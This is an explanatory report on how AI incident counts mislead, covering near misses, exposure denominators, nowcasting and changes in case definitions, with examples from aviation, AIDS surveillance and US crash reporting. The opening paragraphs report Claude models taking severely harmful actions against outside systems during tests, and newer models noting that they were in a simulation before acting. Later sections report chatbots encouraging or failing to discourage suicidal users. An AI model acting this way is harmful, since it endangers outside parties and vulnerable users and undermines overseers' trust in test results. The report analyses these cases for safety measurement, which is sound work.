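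If the connection had been closed, as everyone intended, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody. The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay inside a test. Anthropic later recreated part of the situation in a simulation, where the worst-performing model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Unlike incident counts, these rates have a known denominator. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world, partly because the newer models' output correctly stated, before they acted, that they were in a simulation.

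### Why a rising count can be good news

Anthropic found its first three incidents when it searched 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's recent disclosure of a similar breach. That search missed some runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident after it discovered them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. The known count rose from zero to four in a few weeks because Anthropic looked for breaches that had already happened.

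Near-miss totals depend especially on how vigilant staff are, because there is usually no victim to complain. Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them. After a training campaign, staff report 25%, while the true number falls to 800. The reported total doubles from 100 to 200 even though the company has become safer.

Assuming that a rise reflects only better reporting can be equally wrong. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, recorded errors by American air traffic controllers rose by 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed the increase largely to a new voluntary reporting programme. But in 2013 the US Transportation Department's inspector general pointed out that errors had also risen by 39% at control centres where computers had been detecting them automatically for years. Better reporting by staff could not easily explain that increase, so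 at least part of it was probably real.

AI developers could make the same comparison by running an unchanged detector over a fixed sample of logs and also collecting reports from staff and users. If reports increase but detections don't, people are probably reporting more of what they see. If both increase, the system may have become more dangerous.

### Reporting without blame

People who report a near miss may be admitting a mistake that nobody else noticed, so they need a reason to come forward. American aviation provides one through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents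 or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

A similar scheme for railways, also run by NASA, did much less well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to make the scheme work without the industry's support.

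Support may also be hard to win in AI. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI developers have almost none. AI harms occur in many industries, so no single agency has a position like the FAA's. A close relationship between a regulator and a few powerful developers could make the regulator too lenient.

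Anthropic described its review of the Claude breaches as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faulty processes rather than people to blame. This can make employees more candid, but a company cannot exempt itself from claims by people it harmed. An AI scheme should protect an employee who reports a near miss, and might waive penalties for a company that reports one promptly, but it should not protect either from the consequences of actual harm. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a lower tier of reports could encourage companies to disclose an event first and settle its classification later.

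### Why near misses need their own series

One form can collect both near misses and harms, as it does in many industries, so reporters don't have to classify the event. But the published counts should be separate. In the hospital study, most events in a combined total would have harmed nobody, so a successful campaign for more reports could look like a surge in injuries. Managers judged on that total would have a reason to discourage reporting.

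The AI Incident Database does not make it easy to separate near misses from harms, because its definition of an incident covers both and a single field lists "harmed or nearly harmed parties". A separate field for whether harm had occurred would help, as long as editors could update it. If someone later used a stolen Moltbook token, the record should move from the near-miss series to the harm series and include the date of the change.

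Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses. Such a system could start with a few narrow types of event, such as any test in which a model reaches a real outside system, whether or not it does damage. Engineers could check network logs for these events, much as air traffic controllers use radar to check the distance between aircraft.

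### Can a diffuse harm have a near miss?

Suppose a company tests a chatbot update before release on 10,000 conversations in which users show signs of delusion. The updated chatbot confirms the delusion in 3% of them, compared with 2% for the current version, and the company cancels the release. If a million such conversations take place each week, the update would have added about 10,000 harmful replies a week.

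When a company catches a harmful chatbot update before release, no particular person has narrowly escaped harm, and nobody knows how many users would have become more ill. The near miss exists only as an expected total, which the company can measure by comparing the two versions and multiplying the difference by the planned exposure. The definition would have to use the chatbot's behaviour instead of users' health, because detecting a small change in health before release could take millions of people.

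The cancelled update would count as a hazard under the OECD definition, because it could plausibly have harmed a group of people. It would probably not count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database, because the failure occurred only in testing. Current laws would not require the company to tell anyone about it.

Developers reject many versions of a model during ordinary work, and counting every one as a near miss would make careful testing look dangerous. A workable rule would count an update only if it had passed the company's normal checks, had been approved for release, and increased harmful replies by more than a set amount. If an employee noticed the problem the night before release, the update would count as a near miss, and the record would show that the normal checks had failed. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would not qualify, because it reached users before the company withdrew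 it.

A standing condition cannot have a near miss in this sense while it continues, because the harm is already happening. An analyst could count only a change that nearly made the harm worse, such as an update that would have doubled the existing rate of harmful replies.

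## Telling more harm from more use and more reporting

A company's count of near misses can double because its staff report more of them. Counts of actual harm can mislead in the same way, and they also grow when more people use a system. Every such count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share recorded

Exposure is the amount of contact with a system that could lead to harm, such as the number of conversations or miles driven. The share recorded is the fraction of harmful events that reach the database. In the example below, a chatbot becomes safer while its use triples and journalists take more interest in it.

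| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| **Harms per 100,000 conversations** | 10 | 5 |
| **Total harms** | 100 | 150 |
| **Share recorded** | 10% | 20% |
| **Recorded incidents** | 10 | 30 |

The number of recorded incidents triples, although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. Total harm does rise, but only by half.

If the share of harms recorded stayed the same, it would cancel out when an analyst compared one year with another, but it probably changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public attention brings in more reports, while routine failures get less coverage over time. It treats the loss of coverage as probably the much larger effect.

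An analyst who doesn't know what share of harms was recorded can still set limits on the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far unreported incidents could change an apparent trend. Suppose the share in the example could be anywhere from 5% to 20% in either year. The 10 records could then represent 50 to 200 harms and the 30 records 150 to 600, so the change in total harm could be anywhere from a fall of a quarter to a twelvefold rise.

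### The latest totals

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds the 2023 total of 149 and presents the series under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". Documented harm accelerated, but the totals do not show whether AI became more harmful to use, because they do not account for exposure to AI or the share of incidents recorded.

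Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that editors added another 148 records between May and July 2026. Atherton had counted 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake election videos there and then searched older local coverage. Another record in the batch concerns an event dated January 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's totals for past years keep changing, so a chart drawn today may not match one drawn next year.

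The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Its software groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a new entry. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. This measure adjusts for growing media interest in AI, but it would also fall if there were a surge of articles about AI companies' stock prices.

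### News coverage and California's collision reports

Most AI systems have no independent count of incidents that could be used to check a database. Driverless cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

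From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded between zero and 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow reporting does not explain the weak match. The highest correlation, found by shifting the news-based series by two months, was only 0.199, which chance could still have produced.

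The two series even moved in opposite directions after a serious accident. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. Incidents in the news-based series rose slightly over the next six months, though again by an amount that chance could explain.

Small numbers account for part of the mismatch. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists cover a random 6% of them. The number covered would average 0.6 a month and vary mostly by chance, so its expected correlation with total collisions would be only about 0.37, which is still higher than the actual correlation.

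The two series also have different definitions. California counts even minor collisions, but only those by test vehicles in the state. The AI Incident Database includes near harm and incidents elsewhere, and its driverless-car records include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. So the comparison cannot show what share of California's collisions reached the news. Measuring that share would require matching individual collisions to database records.

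The comparison shows that monthly counts from news coverage are a poor guide to how many collisions happen. It provides little evidence on whether the records describe individual accidents accurately, or whether totals over several years would match better. News-based counts are probably worse for diffuse harm, because there is no single event, such as a crash, for journalists to report.

### Late reports and phases

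Abraham and colleagues first corrected the raw counts for late reports, using a method called nowcasting. An analyst measures how long past incidents took to reach the database and uses those delays to estimate how many recent ones are still missing. If 40% of incidents usually arrive within a month, and the database has eight from last month, the estimated total is 8 / 0.4 = 20.

For driverless cars, the correction applied to the latest six months. The fitted curve implies a median reporting delay of about 17 days. The mean is much higher, at 170 days, because a few reports arrive very late.

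This correction works badly for delayed harm because the longest delays cannot yet appear in recent data. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years from their estimates. No correction of this kind can recover harms that nobody ever reports.

They then assigned each month to one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phase depends on how the number of incidents compares with the series' average and on the recent trend.

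| Phase | Intended meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidenced occurrence** | Nobody has recorded an incident | Zero incidents |
| **Rare occurrence** | Incidents are sporadic | Low and rising |
| **Rapid expansion, unmitigated** | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising |
| **Endemic, unmitigated** | The rate stays high | High and not rising |
| **Endemic, mitigated** | Safeguards have reduced a continuing harm | Moderate and not rising |
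| **Rare, mitigated** | Safeguards keep incidents few and mild | Low and not rising |

When Abraham and colleagues applied these rules separately to the news-based series and to California's, the phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by chance. To calculate how many, an analyst multiplies the two series' shares of months in each phase and adds up the results, which here gives 9.7%. Cohen's kappa then measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two series achieved:

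kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

As with the earlier agreement scores, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the phase in one series is almost no help in predicting the phase in the other. Much of the mismatch comes from the 46 of the 85 compared months in which the AI Incident Database had no incidents. Those months could not match because California never had a month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. A third of the other 39 months matched. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the stated dates span 74 months, not 85.

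Another weakness is that the rules label a harm "mitigated" from the numbers alone, without evidence that any safeguard worked. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. In a second study, on deepfakes, the six-phase rules labelled the period since March 2022 "endemic, mitigated". The researchers chose "unmitigated" instead because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

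For driverless cars, they demonstrated expert judgement by reading the news-based records themselves. They picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is weaker evidence than a test with an independent panel, since they had access to the state's data. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that total risk therefore depends mainly on miles driven. Because of that assumption, the result cannot show whether the cars became safer.

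### A method for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure and harm separately, then compare how fast each has grown. They start with a question of the form "among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For driverless cars, they asked how many incidents involving injury or property damage occurred per million miles on US public roads in 2024 and in 2025.

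The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as mandatory crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains.

The rule is to abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result. The two trends then give one of four verdicts:

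| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is too small or too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable.

Reported incidents involving driverless cars rose from 537 to 1,021, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, so the verdict was "mitigating". The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate that depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which Mengesha and colleagues put at the average of 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both still below 9.4.

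They abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In the best available data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody had exposure data either, because attackers don't announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source measures this directly, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial ones:

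1. **Users.** From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** They multiplied users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
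3. **Harm.** They multiplied the conversations by the estimated share of undesirable replies, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The rate fell from 60% to 33% while exposure tripled, so the verdict was again "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

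Total harm rose from 2024 to 2025, but by the end of 2025 the monthly level had apparently fallen below the 2024 average. Applied month by month, the same inputs give roughly 640,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and about 120,000 a month in the last quarter, compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

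A simulation estimated the probability of each verdict. It varied each harm estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, as approximate 95% ranges, then classified many random combinations. The reported probabilities are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of the combinations and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, treats only the remaining 68% as classifiable, and divides that between the verdicts. The resulting 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. The adjustment deliberately makes the result more cautious when the evidence points both ways.

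### Records that summarise many events

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for a lower limit on the harm. They found only two matching records for 2024, each about one suicide. The 12 records for 2025 described earlier raised the count from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Two summary records account for nearly all of the increase. Records about individual people rose from two to six. One of the summaries covers OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT may have responded well to those users, so they belong in the estimate of exposure rather than the count of harm. The database total is therefore not a safe lower limit on the amount of harm.

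The search procedure also rules out claiming a trend if either year has fewer than three matching records, and 2024 had only two. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the increase as consistent with their main estimate, though it adds almost no support for that estimate.

The OECD's monitor had the same problem. A search returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing summaries and duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The separate record type suggested earlier for population studies would also suit these summaries.

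### How much depends on one company's figures

The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable replies. If the true share of users at risk were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, both totals would double and the rates would still be 60% and 33%. The rate falls almost entirely because of the assumed quality of ChatGPT's replies.

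Those assumptions are weak because they draw on tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so real conversations may have gone wrong much less often than 60% of the time.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared OpenAI's October 2025 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesirable answers. Applying the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onward would make the 2025 rate about 42% instead of 33%.

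Mengesha and colleagues then apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from about 75% to 60% over the two years. If other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, the overall rate would again be about 42%, or about 48% if the clinicians' figure is also right for ChatGPT. At 48%, the rate would still have fallen, but by 12 percentage points instead of 27.

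Even this calculation assumes that all chatbots started at 60%. If users moved from safer products to more dangerous ones, the rate could have fallen less or risen. Chatbots do differ in how safe they are. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested newer models on simulated users in crisis and reports high-intensity harm rates of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5. In one run with a simulated teenage girl, both models asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and offered no referral.

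Chatbots designed as companions may differ more. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with transcripts donated by users of companion apps. When users expressed inner distress, Character.AI was 17 percentage points more likely than GPT-4.1 to give a reply with no real substance. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. The market-wide average could therefore improve without any benefit to the group at greatest risk. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for companion apps. These would be more useful than a more precise average, but the companies would have to publish the data.

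### Denominators for diffuse and delayed harm

Conversations or automated decisions are usually a suitable denominator for repeated harm, because each one is a separate chance for the system to fail. Diffuse harm builds up in people, so its denominator should be the number of users and the time they spend with the system.

Measuring harm per user instead of per conversation can reverse a trend. Suppose the average user has ten conversations a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A year later, the average user has 30, of which 1 in 2,000 is harmful. The rate per conversation has halved, but harmful conversations per 100 users have risen from 1 to 1.5 a month, so a developer could truthfully report an improvement while its users faced more risk.

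Developers hold the figures on use, and analysts cannot easily convert one published rate into another. For example, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users includes only explicit signs of suicidal thinking, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs.

For delayed harm, the denominator should be the number of people exposed when the harm began, not the number using the system when the harm appears. Suppose a lender scored 100,000 people in 2021 and 500,000 in 2026, and 50 people lose their homes in 2026 because of their 2021 scores. The rate of harm is 1 in 2,000. Dividing by the 2026 total would give 1 in 10,000, which understates the risk, and the error increases with the system's growth.

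Lenders, employers and public agencies usually hold these older figures, because they use the system to make decisions about people. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* calls partnerships with such organisations the most direct way to get denominators. Without their cooperation, even a basic count may be missing. Seven US federal agencies had made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who make most such searches. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether a rise in wrongful arrests comes from worse matches or more searches.

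Laws that require incident reports could also require figures on use, in units that match the harm. California already does this for driverless test cars by collecting both collisions and miles driven.

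## How a new definition changes the apparent trend

Dividing crashes by miles driven corrects for a growing fleet, but not for a change in what counts as a crash. When an agency rewrites its case definition, the count can double or halve even if the events are as common as before. This happened to US AIDS figures in 1993.

### How reported AIDS cases doubled in a year

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the immune system. Until the end of 1992, US health departments mainly counted people with HIV as AIDS cases if they had developed one of a list of illnesses that are rare in people with healthy immune systems. Activists and some doctors objected that the list left out many seriously ill women and people who injected drugs.

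On January 1, 1993, CDC added three illnesses to its AIDS case definition for people aged 13 and over: pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. An HIV-infected person also now counted as a case if they had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per microlitre of blood, even if they had no listed illness.

Reported AIDS cases among adults and adolescents rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. CDC had projected a 75% rise and attributed the difference to how quickly health departments adopted the new criteria. Nearly half of the 1993 cases qualified on the blood test alone. The count fell to 79,674 in 1994, according to CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*.

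CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* estimates that the number of people developing a listed illness rose by about 3% in 1993, though someone who saw only these totals might have concluded that the epidemic doubled and then began to recede. For each person who had qualified only on the blood test, CDC estimated when a listed illness would appear, using data on how long other patients with similar CD4 counts had taken to develop one. It then added these estimates to the illnesses doctors had diagnosed.

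| Measure | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported cases, under the definition in force** | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| **Reported cases with a condition on the old list** | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| **Estimated new diagnoses of a listed illness** | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |

CDC warned against treating the second row as a fair comparison, because a health department that had reported someone based on the blood test might never report the illness that followed.

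Even the 3% rise still includes some effect of the new definition. CDC could not estimate when people with the three added illnesses would have met the old definition, so it kept them in the count. They made up 4% of the estimated diagnoses in 1992 and 8% in 1993. Removing them all would turn the 3% rise into a 1% fall, but that would remove too many, because some of them would have developed an illness on the old list anyway. The old definition would probably have shown little change.

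CDC's totals for 1993 also differ from one report to the next. For people aged 13 and over, it gave 103,500 cases in March 1994, 105,990 that November and 105,676 in early 1995. Including children brought the last figure to 106,618.

### Backlog, earlier recognition and newly eligible cases

Part of the 1993 increase came from a backlog. Many people had met the new criteria before 1993, but health departments could not report their cases until January. Reports peaked at 33,875 in the first quarter and fell to 18,957 in the fourth.

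Two rough calculations suggest that the backlog accounts for somewhere between half and two-thirds of the 1993 increase in reports. If 1994 was a normal year under the new rule, the backlog was the difference between the 1993 and 1994 totals, or about 26,000 cases. The other calculation uses the date of diagnosis. Cases diagnosed in an earlier year rose from 42% of reports in 1992 to 56% in 1993, an increase of about 37,000 cases.

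Much of this backlog existed because the new rule recognised cases earlier. The blood test identified people a median of 19 months before they developed a listed illness. Suppose 1,000 people a month pass the CD4 threshold, and each falls ill exactly 19 months later. Both rules eventually count 1,000 people a month, but on the day the rule changes, 19,000 people have passed the threshold and are not yet ill, and all of them become reportable at once.

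Other people would never have met the old rule, for example because they died before developing a listed illness. In a stable epidemic, only these cases would raise the count permanently. The 1994 total was still 63% above that of 1992, but CDC's figures do not separate the increase due to such people from that due to a backlog that was still clearing.

The new rule also changed who was counted. Reported cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men. Some of that difference reflected changes in the epidemic, since CDC's consistent estimates show a 23% rise among people infected through heterosexual contact and a 1% fall among gay and bisexual men. But people with haemophilia had the largest rise of any exposure group, 189%, even though new infections among them had been rare since 1985. CDC suggests that doctors tested them more often, so more of them had a CD4 count on file.

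The effect also varied by state. The added criteria accounted for 35% of 1993 cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, so correcting both states' figures with the national average would have given the wrong result for each.

### Hubei in 2020 and Lyme disease in 2022

On February 13, 2020, the Chinese province of Hubei announced 14,840 new COVID-19 cases for the previous day, up from 1,638 a day earlier. Of these, 13,332 were "clinically diagnosed", a new category for patients who had signs of pneumonia on a chest scan but no positive test. Tests were scarce, and officials said the change would help patients get treatment sooner. Many of the patients had fallen ill days or weeks earlier.

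Hubei published the new category separately, so anyone could subtract it. Doing so left 1,508 cases, 8% fewer than the day before. China's National Health Commission dropped the category about a week later, which created a second break in the series.

Tsang and colleagues (2020, The Lancet Public Health) examined seven successive versions of China's case definition for COVID-19. They estimated that China would have counted 232,000 cases by February 20, instead of 55,508, if it had used the fifth version from the start and had enough tests. Each early change that broadened the definition also made the epidemic appear to grow faster than it did.

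The US change to the Lyme disease definition was harder to undo. Since 2022, states where the disease is common have counted cases on laboratory evidence alone, without asking doctors about symptoms. Kugeler and colleagues (2024, Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report) found 62,551 reported cases in 2022, 1.7 times the annual average for 2017 to 2019. The rate rose by about 73% in the states that used the new rule and by about 10% in the others, which still required clinical information. This gap suggests that the new rule was the main cause of the increase.

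The new rule saves health departments a lot of work and makes reporting more consistent across the affected states. But those states' new records often lack the clinical details that the old rule required, so nobody can apply the old rule to them. In Hubei, by contrast, the announcement included the information needed to correct the series.

### Counting the same period both ways

The most reliable repair is to apply both definitions to the same period and calculate a comparability ratio:

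comparability ratio = cases under the new definition / cases under the old definition

Suppose a database records 400 incidents in one year under its old definition and 620 under its new one. The next year it uses only the new definition and records 650. Comparing 650 with 400 gives an apparent rise of 62.5%, but the real rise, from 620 to 650, is 4.8%. Dividing 650 by 1.55, the ratio of the first year's two counts (620 / 400), gives about 419 incidents on the old scale, which is also 4.8% more than 400.

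The United States adopted a new international classification of causes of death in 1999. Anderson and colleagues (2001, National Vital Statistics Reports) compared the old and new codes on death certificates from 1996. The number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia under the new rules was 0.698 times the number under the old rules, mainly because more of these deaths were assigned to another underlying illness. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by 31%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,730 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.698 gives about 64,100, so nearly the whole fall came from the change in coding.

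A small error in the ratio can reverse a small trend. If the true ratio in the incident example were 1.65 instead of 1.55, the 650 incidents would equal 394 on the old scale, a slight fall. An error this large could occur if editors applied both rules to only a sample of cases. The ratio also becomes less reliable for years further from the overlap, because the mix of incidents that the two rules treat differently may change.

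A backlog of older cases in the overlap period distorts the ratio between new and old counts. Dividing all the AIDS cases reported in 1993 by those with a condition on the old list gives a ratio of about 2.15. Dividing the 1994 total by that ratio would show cases on the old scale falling by almost a quarter, when CDC expected a small rise. Grouping cases by date of diagnosis, or by date of harm for AI incidents, avoids most of this distortion.

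### Recounting old records

Without an overlap period, an analyst may be able to reclassify the old records. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did this by hand for crashes of highly automated vehicles. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash.

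The researchers reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 after removing those that were out of scope or incompletely described. Only 22% were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, or all three discussed it. They call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

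A language model can classify crashes faster than human coders, but it makes its own errors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply a similar written test to a set of crashes chosen to match the earlier study's. The model classified 26.8% as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the hand-coded results. If a database switched from human coders to this model partway through a series, the count would rise by about a quarter with no change in the crashes.

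The descriptions may also be incomplete. The model classified 17.9% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as not reportable, in every case because the description didn't mention the airbag. An archive therefore needs to keep the coded fields as well as the text.

### The 2025 change to US crash reports

The crash reports in both studies come from a standing order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The order covers automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 changed what companies must report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe most of the changes.

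| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated driving, minor damage only** | Every crash | Damage probably above $1,000, no other vehicle involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| **Level 2, vehicle towed away** | Reportable | Reportable only if the crash meets another criterion |
| **Pedestrians and cyclists** | Any involvement in the crash | The vehicle must have struck them |
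| **More than one company responsible** | Each could have to report | Usually only one reports |

Crashes that send someone to hospital, kill someone or set off an airbag must still be reported for both kinds of system. The main category no longer reported is minor collisions in which another vehicle hits an automated one. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which the automated vehicle was stationary, because such reports seldom help it find defects.

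This makes the old and new counts differ in the mix of crashes as well as the total. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, and in 80 of them another vehicle hits the automated one. If half of those 80 cause little damage and hurt nobody, 100 crashes count under the old rule and 60 under the new one. The share of counted crashes in which the automated vehicle did the hitting rises from 20% to 33%, although the fleet's driving has not changed.

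Waymo (2025) calls the new requirement "asymmetric" and has stopped comparing its rate of all property-damage crashes with that of human drivers. It expects no effect on its figures for injuries, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes, because these must be reported under both versions of the rule. Analysts can compare such outcomes before and after the change if the companies' reporting practices stay the same.

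### What happened to the crash counts

The totals rose despite the narrower rule. After removing duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope, Jang counted 828 incidents for 2021 to 2024 (about 20 a month) and 1,622 for January 2025 to August 2026 (about 81 a month). Estimated mileage more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 alone, so growth in use could easily conceal the effect of the amendment.

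If the new rule removed many minor crashes, serious ones should make up a larger share of those that remain. Subtracting Jang's figures for 2021 to 2024 from the totals for the whole period gives a mixed answer:

| Share of incidents with | 2021–2024 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **An evident injury or an airbag deployment** | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| **An evident injury, an airbag deployment or any towed vehicle** | 29.3% | 49.9% |
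| **A description suggesting a definite or possible police report** | 35.6% | 20.4% |

The first measure barely moved, the second rose sharply and the third fell. Towing is a poor indicator of damage, because companies often tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving even if it has little damage. The later period also includes more than five months under the old rule, and the companies and cities in the data changed. These figures therefore can't show how many crashes the amendment removed from the data.

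The change also matters for the comparison by Mengesha and colleagues, who found that incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The amendment took effect in mid-2025. If 60% of that year's miles came after it, and the new rule excluded 30% of the crashes in that period, the 2025 rate would have been about 6.6 under the old rule. To explain the whole fall, the new rule would have had to exclude about 70% of the later crashes. Their conclusion that the risk per mile fell is probably still right, but the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

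NHTSA cannot produce an overlap count from its own files because it no longer receives reports of the excluded crashes. The companies probably could, since NHTSA expects that operators of automated vehicles normally monitor all their crashes. NHTSA could ask the largest operators to classify a year of crashes under both rules.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* makes the break easy to see by offering separate files for the periods before and after June 16, 2025. According to the same page, NHTSA's charts now group crashes by the system in use rather than the system the vehicle had, which is another reason not to join old charts to new ones.

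### Changes of method in AI incident databases

The breaks in AI incident databases are harder to locate. The AI Incident Database issued a second version of its editorial guide on October 1, 2026. In it, Atherton and McGregor record practices that editors had developed over time, so the guide's date does not show when each practice began. The guide does not include counts of the same reports under both versions.

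The guide's rules apply by default to new records and to those that editors are actively revising, so older records may follow earlier conventions. For example, the guide expands the standard labels for AI agents and coding assistants, but an editor who corrects an old record for some other reason does not have to add missing labels. A chart of incidents involving AI agents could show a rise partly because editors label recent records more thoroughly.

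Counts can change without any new incident. The guide warns that a company's total may change when editors merge two of its entries, and it advises researchers to record the date they downloaded the data. Comparing a past year's figures in two downloads would show how much they had changed, but would not separate late additions from reclassified records.

Changes to the OECD monitor's software can change its counts. If its window for grouping news articles were ten days instead of four, two articles published a week apart about the same event would make one entry instead of two. Replacing the language model that labels the entries could also change the totals. The OECD could easily run the old and new software on the same archived articles and publish both counts, which would be harder for a database with human editors.

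Both databases could record which version of the rules each entry follows. Researchers could then leave out records made under an older version or select them for a recount, and readers could see when a chart combines several definitions.

### New York's change before the first report

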